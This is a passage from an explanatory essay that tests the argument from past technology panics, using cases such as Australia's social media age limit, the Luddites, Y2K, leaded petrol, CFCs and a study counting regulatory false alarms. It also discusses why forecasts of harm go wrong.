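Some of the largest penalties concern other harms. In two New Mexico cases, courts ordered Meta to pay more than $940 million for failing to protect young users from sexual exploitation, and $25 billion for misleading people about data privacy. Meta says it will appeal both verdicts. Neither case shows whether scrolling makes teenagers depressed, but the first shows that "social media harms children" covers several claims, some easier to prove than others.

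Governments have also begun to set age limits. On 10 December 2025 Australia started to require the main platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Within days the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?* (2026). Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, is following more than 4,000 children and their families for two years. These are its figures for the first three months:

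| Measure | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 10 to 15 with an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children aged 10 to 15 using social media at all | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Parents unaware of their child's recent use | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Children using messaging apps daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |

A smaller study reached a similar result. Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 people aged 12 to 17. After three months, more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts (Khaama Press, *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban*, 2026). Luke Wolfenden, one of the researchers, told a Korean television report that only 66% had faced an age check (정 and 신, *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?*, 2026). The most common check only required them to type in their age.

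In CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*, Peter Malinauskas, the state premier who began the campaign for the limit, argues that children will evade it but will use social media less than they would have without it. The same report quotes Noah Jones, who was 15 when the limit began and is now a witness in a High Court challenge to it. He calls social media "the modern town square" and says the law blocks young people from information. Other critics want governments to regulate addictive design instead. They warn that stricter age checks would make more people hand over identity documents and could push children towards less moderated parts of the internet.

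The Australian results so far mostly measure whether children obey the law. If four in five of them still use the platforms, researchers can't learn much from their mental health about the effects of stopping. Better enforcement might eventually provide evidence of those effects.

Even if the fear of radio was a false alarm, it is weak evidence about whether Instagram harms children. Some of today's claims rest on associations, as Preston's did, but children's exposure to media has grown. American children in 1934 reported spending about 10 hours a week with media, while by 2019 British children were spending 20.5 hours a week online. Social media platforms also select what to show each child based on what has held that child's attention before, which no radio station could do. These differences do not prove that social media is harmful.

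### What economists expected machines to do

Economists were arguing about machines and jobs before the Industrial Revolution had properly begun. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) compares the economists' predictions with what happened.

Thomas Mortimer wrote in 1772 that he hoped never to see machines such as sawmills, because they would put thousands of useful people out of work. Sir James Steuart was less worried when he wrote in 1767. He thought machines would cause unemployment only if they arrived very suddenly, and that this unemployment would be temporary, while the gain in productivity would last.

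David Ricardo, the leading economist of his generation, had believed that machinery benefited everyone, but in 1821 he wrote that it was "often very injurious" to workers. He reasoned that employers paid wages out of a limited fund of capital. Suppose a manufacturer has £1,000 and spends all of it on wages. If he spends £400 on a machine instead, he has only £600 left for wages, so he must employ fewer people or pay them less. Ricardo thought this would happen only in certain conditions, and he expected it to correct itself, because higher productivity would lead to more saving, which would eventually raise the demand for labour.

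By 1848 John Stuart Mill doubted that improvements often hurt workers as a whole, even temporarily. Most of these economists, including the worried ones, expected a painful transition followed by a better life, but they disagreed about how bad the transition would be and how long it would last. Few of them predicted permanent mass unemployment, so the failure of that prediction does not discredit the rest.

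### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddites were textile workers who broke machines in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1816. People now use their name for anyone who dislikes new technology, but their complaints varied from place to place.

In Nottingham, where the movement began, workers mostly objected to low wages and their employers' working practices. They smashed stocking frames, a type of knitting machine more than two centuries old, so they can't have been protesting simply against a new invention. In Lancashire, workers in dispute with their employers seem to have attacked machines because they were convenient targets. The Yorkshire croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth to a smooth finish, come closest to the popular image. They were well organised and wanted to slow mechanisation.

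Many Luddites were skilled men who had served seven-year apprenticeships in trades the law had once protected. Transformer puts the number of active Luddites in the low thousands at most, when as many as a million people worked in textiles. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Lord Byron was one of the few to speak against the death penalty, saying in his first speech in the House of Lords that only "absolute want" could have driven the men to break machines.

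Farm workers in the Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832 also had mixed motives. They attacked threshing machines but were just as angry about cheap Irish labour. Unlike the Luddites, they had some success, and Mokyr and colleagues count the riots among the few cases in which political action slowed mechanisation.

### Permanent mass unemployment

The most extreme fear about machines is that most people will never find work again, but nobody has yet seen this happen across a whole economy. The evidence from early nineteenth-century Britain is indirect because nobody collected national unemployment figures, but working people complained far more about long hours in the mills than about a lack of work. Machines could do only a limited range of tasks, and they created jobs for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. They also made new products possible, which economists of the time largely missed.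 Those economists could hardly have guessed that a weaver's child might become a telegraph operator.

Economists had mostly lost interest in the question by the late nineteenth century, when living standards were plainly rising, although David Wells noted in 1889 that ordinary people were still worried. The fear returned in the Great Depression. In 1935 Ewan Clague, who later ran the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, predicted that machines would go on displacing workers faster than the economy could reabsorb them. He added that age and death would eventually remove the surplus of older workers. Part of the worry was about tractors, which helped drive people off the land. Edna Lonigan, a Labor Department economist, replied in 1939 that the unemployment had "little to do with machines" and blamed the price system for failing to create new jobs. The worry disappeared when growth returned, which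 fits Lonigan's view better than Clague's.

John Maynard Keynes was more cheerful. In 1930 he described the unemployment of the time as growing pains and imagined that his grandchildren's generation might work fifteen hours a week. Hours did fall, though not that far. In the highly industrialised Western economies, annual hours per worker went from roughly 2,950 in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998. Over the long run, machines reduced work mainly by shortening hours for people with jobs.

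The alarm returned in the United States in the early 1960s, when computers and automatic machine tools were spreading and the country had just been through two recessions close together. In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They expected automated production to need fewer and fewer workers and proposed a guaranteed income for everyone. In 1966 a national commission reported that slow growth in demand was the main cause of the high unemployment. US unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969, helped by spending on the Vietnam War.

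Thirty years later, the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly quoted a union leader's prediction that within thirty years as little as 2% of the world's labour force could produce all the goods people needed. That deadline passed in 2025, when billions of people still had jobs.

The jobs series supports the first premise less clearly than the media series does. Mokyr and colleagues observe that worries about technology have often appeared when economic growth was weak. The fear may partly be a response to hard times, with people blaming whatever machines are spreading when work is scarce. Machinery also spread quickly in the late nineteenth century, when most economists were unconcerned.

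### Losses to particular workers

Fears about particular trades have come true much more often. After 1815, factories quickly wiped out the trades of Britain's handloom weavers and framework knitters, who had worked at home or in small workshops. Their real incomes fell while factory wages rose. Some Luddites had come from these trades, and they were right about their own future, even though machinery did not make workers as a whole poorer in the long run. Travel agents lost jobs in a similar way, though on a smaller scale.

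The new jobs often went to other people. A displaced weaver's children could work in a cotton mill or train as engineers, but that did little for a weaver of fifty. These trades declined over roughly one generation, and after 1840 more of the people who had lost their livelihoods could emigrate to North America. Some of the harm may have spread beyond the workers, as Vickers and Ziebarth suggest in separate research that people whose skills had lost their value to machines may have turned to crime more often.

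An average can hide the losses of particular workers. If a new machine puts 1,000 weavers out of work and creates 1,200 jobs in a town fifty miles away, employment rises by 200, but the weavers are still worse off unless they can move and learn the new work. Anyone who says the fear about jobs was wrong needs to specify whose jobs they mean.

### Long delays before workers gained

Workers who kept their jobs had another reason to complain, because for decades they gained little from the rise in output. Historians dispute the exact figures. Charles Feinstein estimated that British wages hardly rose before 1815 and that by the mid-1850s they were less than 30% higher than in the 1780s, an average increase of less than 0.4% a year.

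The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He called this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Much of the difference went to the owners of capital, and Allen found that inequality grew.

Workers' lives may have improved even less than their wages did. Hans-Joachim Voth argues that workers made their modest gains by working longer and harder in more dangerous and unhealthy workplaces. Jeffrey Williamson thought the unpleasantness of industrial towns mattered little. Coal smoke harmed people's health, for example, but cheap coal also gave them warm homes and better-cooked food. Mokyr and colleagues think the evidence for the pessimistic view has grown stronger.

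Machines were probably not the only cause of the delay. Britain was at war with France for most of the period from 1793 to 1815, and its fast-growing population also held wages down. In the United States, by contrast, real wages generally rose between 1820 and 1860, though those of artisans in the Midwest fell slightly.

British wages eventually caught up with productivity, but by many estimates this took longer than an average working lifetime. The prediction that machines would make workers richer was correct, but a man who started work in a mill in 1790 could have died before it came true for people like him.

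## False alarms, averted harms and late harms

The second premise of the argument from past panics is that the old fears mostly proved wrong, which usually means that the harm never came. Three different outcomes can give that impression:

- A false alarm is a warning of a harm that would not have happened even if nobody had acted on it.
- An averted harm is a harm that did not happen because people acted on the warning.
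- A late harm is a harm that appeared after people had dismissed the warning.

Suppose an engineer warns a town that its river will flood, and the town raises its levee by a metre. Ten years pass without a flood. If the river never reached the top of the old levee, her warning was a false alarm. If it rose half a metre above the old top, the extra height averted a flood. If the town had instead ignored her and the flood had come in the eleventh year, anyone looking back after ten years would have mistaken the warning for a false alarm. The streets stay dry for ten years in all three cases, so people would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as the marks the water left on the levee.

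Few historical cases offer evidence that clear. The next best evidence comes from places that took no precautions, faults that people found while making repairs, and what happened after people relaxed their precautions.

### The year-2000 bug

Y2K is probably the most disputed case. Early programmers stored years as two digits because memory was expensive. In 1999, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1940 would subtract 40 from 99 and get 59. A year later, it would subtract 40 from 00 and get minus 40. One common repair, called windowing, was to choose a pivot year. With a pivot of 50, the program would read 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049 and 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999.

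Nobody knew how much damage unrepaired programs would do. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) recalls fears of power cuts, failed water supplies and vanished bank records. The research company Forrester predicted serious failures in critical systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations, according to Archives of IT. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired a special Senate committee on the problem, said in June 1998 that he didn't know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a worldwide recession (FindLaw, *Year 2000 Report*, 1999).

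*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of Bennett's Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put American spending at about $100 billion, including about $8.5 billion by the federal government. Other estimates ran as high as $225 billion for the United States and from $320 billion to $500 billion for the world.

The committee also collected hundreds of reported failures, though it could not verify each one. About $50 million in Medicare payments arrived a day late. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. The Navajo Nation's police lost seven of their eight dispatch servers, and a court in Bari, Italy, accidentally erased its data for 1999. The committee judged that none of the failures caused serious disruption. A failure in Britain did more lasting harm. A hospital computer program that estimated pregnant women's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome had worked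 for a decade but went wrong in January 2000. As a result, staff told some high-risk women that they needed no further tests, according to an article by Thomas in Gulf Times.

The bug was therefore real, but that doesn't show how much worse things would have been without the repairs. The best evidence comes from countries and organisations that made few. In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist Quiggin (2005) uses this evidence to argue that most of the money was wasted, as he had also said before 2000. Italy's coordinating body did not meet until February 1999, and its head later estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year. Neither country had serious trouble, nor did the many small businesses and schools that had done nothing. Quiggin thinks most organisations should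 have prepared only the few systems that could not stop even briefly, and fixed the others if they broke.

He also argues that officials could have known this by mid-1999. The consultants Gartner Group had estimated that 35% of failures would happen in 1999, because many accounts and forecasts already contained dates in 2000, so 2000 would bring roughly two failures for every one in 1999. Since no critical system had failed in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero. Organisations were repairing their systems throughout 1999, which weakens this calculation because the repairs may have prevented some failures. Quiggin's partial answer is that some poorly prepared organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year without serious trouble.

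Defenders of the spending reply that the less-prepared countries are a poor comparison. The research company IDC estimated that the world had overspent by $70 billion. Chris Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald that the chairman of New Zealand's Y2K commission objected that IDC was looking at countries such as Russia and Vietnam, which depended less on computers. The Senate committee said that countries that started late borrowed tools and experience from those that had started early, and did more in the last two months than outsiders realised. Many set their computers' clocks back. Some poor countries still had trouble. Rankin's January 2000 column, *Rankin On Thursday*, points to major problems in The Gambia, where the committee recorded power cuts and failures in the customs, tax and treasury systems.

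Quiggin thinks the defence is absurd when applied to Italy, which had plenty of computers. He adds that if countries that started late could manage cheaply with tools developed by others, Australia could have done the same. That is a fair point about Australia, but not everyone could have waited, because someone had to develop the tools first.

The strongest evidence of exaggeration comes from the committee that defended the effort. Many of the worst predictions depended on embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and power stations. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2% to 3% of these chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests pointed to a rate of 0.001%, 2,000 to 3,000 times lower, so the fear about chips was largely a false alarm. The fear about billing, payroll and benefits software was better founded, because programmers found real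 faults and some of the programs they missed failed. Even so, more than 70% of companies had reported Y2K glitches in surveys before the New Year, and the public had noticed almost none of them. People could usually fix the faults quickly.

Y2K was partly a false alarm and partly an averted harm, and nobody knows how much of each. Quiggin found that neither the Australian nor the American government had seriously compared the costs of its Y2K programme with the benefits.

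The people who worked on Y2K cannot easily settle from memory whether their repairs averted serious harm. John Koskinen, who led President Clinton's Y2K council, testified in early 2000 that everyone he knew who had worked on the problem believed they had avoided a major risk of systemic failure, according to the Star Tribune's *20 years ago today, Y2K came and went harmlessly*. They had seen the faults, but they also had reason to think their work had mattered. Quiggin points out that anyone who recommended a full repair programme took little personal risk, because a quiet New Year would look like success. The historian Zachary Loeb worries about the opposite mistake, observing in KSJD's *Y2K looking back on the bug that wasn't* (2024) that when people do what a crisis requires, others often remember the crisis as a joke.

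### Ozone and leaded petrol

The evidence for an averted harm is much stronger for the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. They worked out that CFCs are stable enough to drift up intact until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, gives it up to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way.

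Manufacturers called the theory of ozone depletion by CFCs speculative, and for a decade governments did little except restrict CFC spray cans in a few countries. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. Two years later governments agreed to cut CFC production under the Montreal Protocol, which they later tightened into a near-total ban.

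Scientists have to calculate what would have happened if people had kept using CFCs. In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA modelled a world in which CFC production grew by 3% a year, and found that it would lose two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. The figure depends on the assumed growth rate, but measurements also support the mechanism behind it. In 1987 scientists flew instruments into the Antarctic ozone hole and found that ozone fell sharply where the chlorine compound in Molina and Rowland's reaction was abundant. The chlorine has since declined and the ozone layer has begun to recover. Governments averted most of the harm, but the Antarctic hole was a late harm that grew while they waited.

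With leaded petrol they waited much longer. In the early 1920s General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had long known that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after exposure to the additive, and several cities and states banned it. At a conference called by the US Surgeon General in May 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

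The Surgeon General's expert committee examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and in January 1926 reported no good grounds for banning leaded petrol. But it warned that wider use might produce different results, and asked for more research. The industry paid for most of that research over the next forty years, and sales continued. American regulators began to reduce the lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

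Removing lead from petrol provided the missing evidence. Between national surveys in 1976–80 and 1988–91, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre. The change in petrol explains much of the drop, but manufacturers also stopped using lead solder in food cans in those years. In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that childhood exposure to lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

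Someone listing past panics in 1950 would have counted Henderson's warning as a false alarm. Drivers had not died suddenly, and cars had become central to American life. But millions of children had each been harmed a little, and none of them could have known what they had lost.

### Asilomar and grey goo

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most work could resume under precautions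 matched to the estimated danger. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this scheme in 1976.

No epidemic followed, which alone could mean either a false alarm or an averted harm. But scientists also tested the danger. In 1979 researchers reported that they had put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into *E. coli* and given the bacteria to mice. The living bacteria did not infect them. From the late 1970s officials also relaxed the rules for most experiments. If the precautions had been preventing epidemics, relaxing them should have led to some, but none came even though laboratories did far more of this work under much lighter precautions.

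The fear of ordinary gene-splicing was very probably a false alarm, and one that did little harm, since the pause lasted less than a year for most experiments. The same evidence does not cover experiments with dangerous viruses, because laboratories never stopped containing those viruses.

Self-replicating nanotechnology is harder to classify. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that could copy themselves. If each copy took 1,000 seconds to make, one machine would become more than 68 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. Drexler warned that such machines might consume the living world and reduce it to "gray goo". The idea reached a wide audience in 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* that people should give up some lines of research.

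People took hardly any action against grey goo. A few researchers wrote voluntary guidelines, and in 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering concluded that self-replicating machines were too remote a prospect to need regulation. The two bodies were more concerned about whether the tiny particles already in use were safe to inhale. That same year, Drexler himself and Chris Phoenix argued that nanotechnology factories would not need machines that could copy themselves in the wild.

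As a forecast for the early twenty-first century, grey goo was a false alarm rather than an averted harm, because nobody has come close to building the self-replicating machines it would require. Drexler's claim that such machines would be dangerous if somebody built them remains untested. A fear about a technology that does not exist can be wrong about when or whether it will arrive and still be right about what it would do.

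### A count of alleged false alarms

Five cases can't show how often warnings are wrong. The most systematic attempt to count false alarms is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in 2013 in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume, published in 2001, described only dangers that governments ignored. While preparing it, the editors asked industry representatives for cases in which governments had taken precautions that proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples, so Hansen and Tickner set out to find some.

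They searched the literature, interviewed experts and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction. A few books by critics of regulation supplied most of them. To accept a case as a "regulatory false positive", Hansen and Tickner required two things. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", which they put at 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. They judged each case by the reviews of international scientific bodies or, where there were none, by national reviews and then journal articles. They sorted the cases as follows:

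| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

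Only 4 of the 88 cases, about 5%, proved to be false alarms. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are rare and that people should not avoid precautions for fear of them.

The number of false alarms could be higher if their cases were classified differently. They excluded the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism because health agencies never restricted the vaccine, yet it was a false alarm in the ordinary sense and led some parents not to vaccinate their children. The 11 cases in that group also include a real harm, the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. Counting all 11 as false alarms would raise the total to 15, or 17%. If the 32 uncertain cases also proved to be false alarms, the total would rise to 47, more than half.

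The uncertain group is so large partly because Hansen and Tickner required positive evidence of safety, which scientists can rarely supply. They report that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Cox (2007) disputes the other large group, the risks classed as real. In *Regulatory False Positives*, a response to an earlier version of the study, he argues that many of these risks are highly uncertain. For example, he says the study treats regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and statistical associations as known causes. He argues that even a nonexistent risk could be classed as real under such criteria.

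A risk can also be real but much smaller than people feared. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States. The federal assessment they rely on also found no known damage to most forests, so critics had some grounds for saying the danger was exaggerated.

The European Environment Agency, which published the count, was not neutral either. Its chapter *More or less precaution?*, later in the same volume, describes the opponents of precaution as mostly vested interests and scientists too attached to old ways of thinking. This does not make the classifications wrong, but it is a reason to check them, and Hansen and Tickner published them in full so that others could.

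The study also cannot show what share of all warnings are false, because its list contains only alleged false alarms. If anything, false alarms should be overrepresented in it, since critics of regulation presumably chose their best examples. Yet those examples included warnings about the destruction of the ozone layer and about lung cancer from second-hand smoke. The count is good evidence that confident claims that an old fear proved wrong need checking.

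Only two of the four accepted cases, saccharin and food irradiation, were fears of a technology. The others were a crop disease and the 1976 swine flu. When officials planned the flu vaccinations, they knew that twelve soldiers at a New Jersey base had fallen ill and one of them had died, and that the virus resembled the one that caused the catastrophic 1918 pandemic. Vaccines had come too late for most people in the pandemics of 1957 and 1968. Vaccinating the whole country would cost about $135 million, while the 1968 pandemic had cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, it was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5%.

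That sum leaves out side effects, and the programme did harm people. Officials suspended it after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. One of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, but the full committee never properly discussed the idea. Officials had good reasons for preparing for a pandemic but weaker ones for vaccinating people before one appeared.

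### Selection and invention in the record

Most people learn about past fears from collections of old predictions, whose compilers look for amusing errors. Suppose that experts have issued 100 warnings, of which 40 were false alarms, 30 led people to avert a harm and 30 came true late. A compiler picks 30 of the false alarms and 10 of the averted harms, which look like false alarms because people have forgotten the repairs. He leaves out the late harms, such as lead poisoning, because they aren't funny. All 40 entries look like mistakes, although 60 of the 100 warnings were right.

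Something like this happened with Y2K. *Fears of Generative AI Reminiscent of Past Moral Panics*, a newspaper column (Magid, 2024), lists the bug among past panics. Magid recalls hearing on New Year's morning that nothing horrible had happened, but he doesn't mention the repairs, which he credits in his longer article. None of the column's historical examples is a warning that people should have taken more seriously. He could have included asbestos, which British factory inspectors reported as a danger to workers' lungs in 1898, a century before Britain banned it. The first volume of *Late lessons* has the opposite bias, and someone who read only that volume might think that warnings are always right.

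Some entries are also inaccurate. In 1545 the Swiss scholar Conrad Gessner complained about the confusing and harmful number of books, in the preface to a huge catalogue he had compiled to help people find the ones they wanted. Magid dates the complaint to 1565 and says Gessner worried that reading could be "confusing and harmful".

Radio's most famous panic was also smaller than its reputation suggests. On 30 October 1938 the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's adaptation of *The War of the Worlds*, in which news bulletins describe a Martian invasion. The next day's newspapers reported terror across the country. The psychologist Hadley Cantril later estimated, mainly from a poll taken six weeks after the broadcast, that six million people had heard it. By his estimate, about 28% of them took it for news and 70% of those, about 1.2 million people, were frightened.

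The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in *Slate* in 2013 that the panic was largely a myth. A ratings company had telephoned 5,000 households that evening, and only about 2% said they were listening to Welles. By the time of Cantril's poll, weeks of publicity may have led people to remember hearing a programme they had missed. Newspapers were losing advertising to radio and had a motive to make radio look irresponsible. Some listeners were frightened, and some telephoned the police, but there is little evidence that crowds fled into the streets.

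The claim that early railway passengers expected to suffocate is weaker still. It usually rests on a sentence attributed to the Irish science writer Dionysius Lardner, that people travelling by rail at high speed would be unable to breathe and would die. Many collections of bad predictions include the sentence, but none seems to give a source in Lardner's writings. Opponents of the early lines had a more sensible worry, that smoke from the engine would make the air in long tunnels dangerous to breathe. Engineers dealt with this by digging ventilation shafts, and most passengers found tunnels merely unpleasant. But in March 1944 a crowded steam train stalled in a tunnel near Balvano, in southern Italy, and carbon monoxide from its engines killed more than 500 people.

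## Why predictions of harm go wrong

Many old warnings were partly right, but forecasters have also predicted disasters far larger than anything that followed. Several of their mistakes were in estimating simple quantities. A technology's yearly harm depends on how many people use it and how much harm each use does, and a forecaster can get either number badly wrong.

### Early versions, adaptation and slow adoption

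One common mistake is to judge a technology by its first version. Forecasters multiply the harm each current machine does by the number of people who will one day own one. Early household refrigerators, for example, used poisonous gases as coolants, and in the late 1920s leaks of one of them, methyl chloride, killed several people in Chicago. Suppose 100,000 of these refrigerators cause ten deaths a year. A forecaster who expects ten million refrigerators would predict 1,000 deaths a year. That prediction holds only if manufacturers keep selling the same machine, and the deaths give them a strong reason to change it. In the 1930s they moved to CFCs, which don't burn and are far less poisonous, and refrigerators spread to nearly every American home without mass poisoning.

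Users, governments and other firms adapt too. In 1921 road accidents killed about 24 people for every 100 million miles that Americans drove, according to US government figures. By 2019 the rate was about 1.1, after carmakers added better brakes and seat belts, states tested drivers and punished drunk ones, and engineers built safer roads. Someone who ignored adaptation and applied the 1921 rate to the miles driven in 2019 would have predicted nearly 800,000 deaths that year, more than twenty times the actual toll of about 36,000. But adaptation did not solve the problem, because Americans drove so much more that annual deaths nearly tripled.

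A warning can prompt people to adapt. In *Better Forecasts*, Vanston remarks that the best forecasts often fail to come true because decision makers have acted on them.

Forecasters also tend to assume that everyone will adopt an invention at once. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, nearly twenty years after the first power stations opened. Motors took about another twenty years to reach half. Owners did not want to scrap working steam engines, and they had to rearrange the whole factory to gain much from motors. Slow adoption spreads a harm over decades, which gives workers time to retire or retrain and legislators time to see what is going wrong.

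Adoption can also be fast. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, as Grady and Castro report, because anyone with a web browser could try it. But trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a business around one, so user counts can overstate how much has changed.

### Possible dangers and dreaded ones

People also mistake possible events for likely ones, and vivid detail makes this mistake easier. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and others the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second probability can't be higher, because the first covers a suspension for any reason. Yet the forecasters who read about an invasion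 gave an average probability of 0.47%, while the rest gave 0.14%.

A story feels more probable when it gives reasons for events, even though every added step makes it less probable. For example, an invasion that leads to a break in diplomatic relations can seem more likely than a break in relations alone. If a predicted disaster needs five independent steps, each with an even chance of happening, its probability is about 3%. This kind of calculation can also make people complacent, because a forecaster who works out one route to a disaster may overlook several others.

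Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, describes a related confusion in arguments about violent video games. After an upsetting crime, people learn that the culprit played such games and assume the games were the most likely cause. Suppose nine in ten teenage boys play them. Then about nine in ten teenage boys who commit murder would have played them even if the games had no effect.

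People also dread some kinds of risk more than others, regardless of how many people die. From the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked volunteers to rate dozens of hazards for overall riskiness and for qualities such as how new, controllable and deadly they seemed. Many of these qualities were correlated, and a statistical analysis reduced them to two main dimensions, which Slovic called dread risk and unknown risk. Hazards high in dread risk seem uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom they harm. Those high in unknown risk seem new, invisible, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by scientists. Nuclear power scored high on both.

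In a 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic showed how different groups had ranked 30 activities and technologies, with 1 as the riskiest. These are four of them:

| Hazard | Members of the League of Women Voters | College students | Experts on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

The experts' rankings closely followed estimated annual deaths. The other groups knew that nuclear power killed few people in an ordinary year, but thought a bad year could be catastrophic. The samples were small, with only 15 experts, and the laypeople came from one city in Oregon.

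Slovic did not conclude that the public was simply mistaken. An average number of deaths leaves out things people reasonably care about, such as the chance of a catastrophe and whether the victims agreed to the risk. Dread leads to bad forecasts when people judge how likely an event is by how much they dread it. A new technology is unfamiliar, so it tends to worry people more than an old one that does the same damage.

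### Who gains from alarm

Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, adds an explanation based on motives. He uses "technopanic" for an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology, especially one that young people use. He thinks these panics depend on "threat inflation", a term from foreign policy research for attempts by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify.

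Thierer gives six reasons why pessimism dominates debates about information technology. Parents worry about what their children enjoy, and people remember the past as better than it was. Bad news attracts an audience, and interest groups profit from fear. Intellectuals look down on popular tastes. Finally, people tend to think that the media influence others more than themselves. Those who call for censorship, for instance, rarely say that the material has corrupted them. Psychologists call this tendency the third-person effect.

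Thierer's best evidence on campaigners concerns the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American charity whose work he praises. It repeatedly said that online child pornography was a business worth $20 billion a year, but could produce no evidence for the figure when a *Wall Street Journal* columnist looked into it. Thierer points out that the charity's income grows with the threats it identifies. Companies have similar motives. During the alarm about predators on social networks in the 2000s, some firms that sold age-checking software urged lawmakers to make it compulsory, although others doubted that it worked. Thierer also cites the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, who argues that politicians want voters to see them acting and that researchers find it easier to win grants for studying a problem than for showing that there isn't one.

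Grady and Castro also give the example of musicians, who feared that recordings would take their jobs. In 1930 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, asked federal regulators to limit the playing of records on the radio, and in 1942 it barred its members from making recordings. Grady and Castro call this fear clearly unfounded because recordings did not replace live shows. But around 1930, films with recorded sound put thousands of cinema musicians out of work, including some of the union's members. The union also stood to gain from the alarm, and it eventually ended the ban in return for royalties.

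Motives explain how forcefully people warn of a danger better than they explain whether the warning is wrong. Thierer mostly collects examples of exaggeration by people with something to gain, so he can't show how common it is. He also treats talk of a "digital Pearl Harbor" as threat inflation. That comparison was overblown, but cyberattacks were a real danger. In 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world and halted shipping terminals and drug factories, causing damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion.

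Some people also gain from reassuring the public. The lead industry paid for decades of research into its own product. Thierer opposes precautionary regulation of the internet, and technology companies help fund the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that first published the panic-cycle model.

### Testing the panic-cycle model

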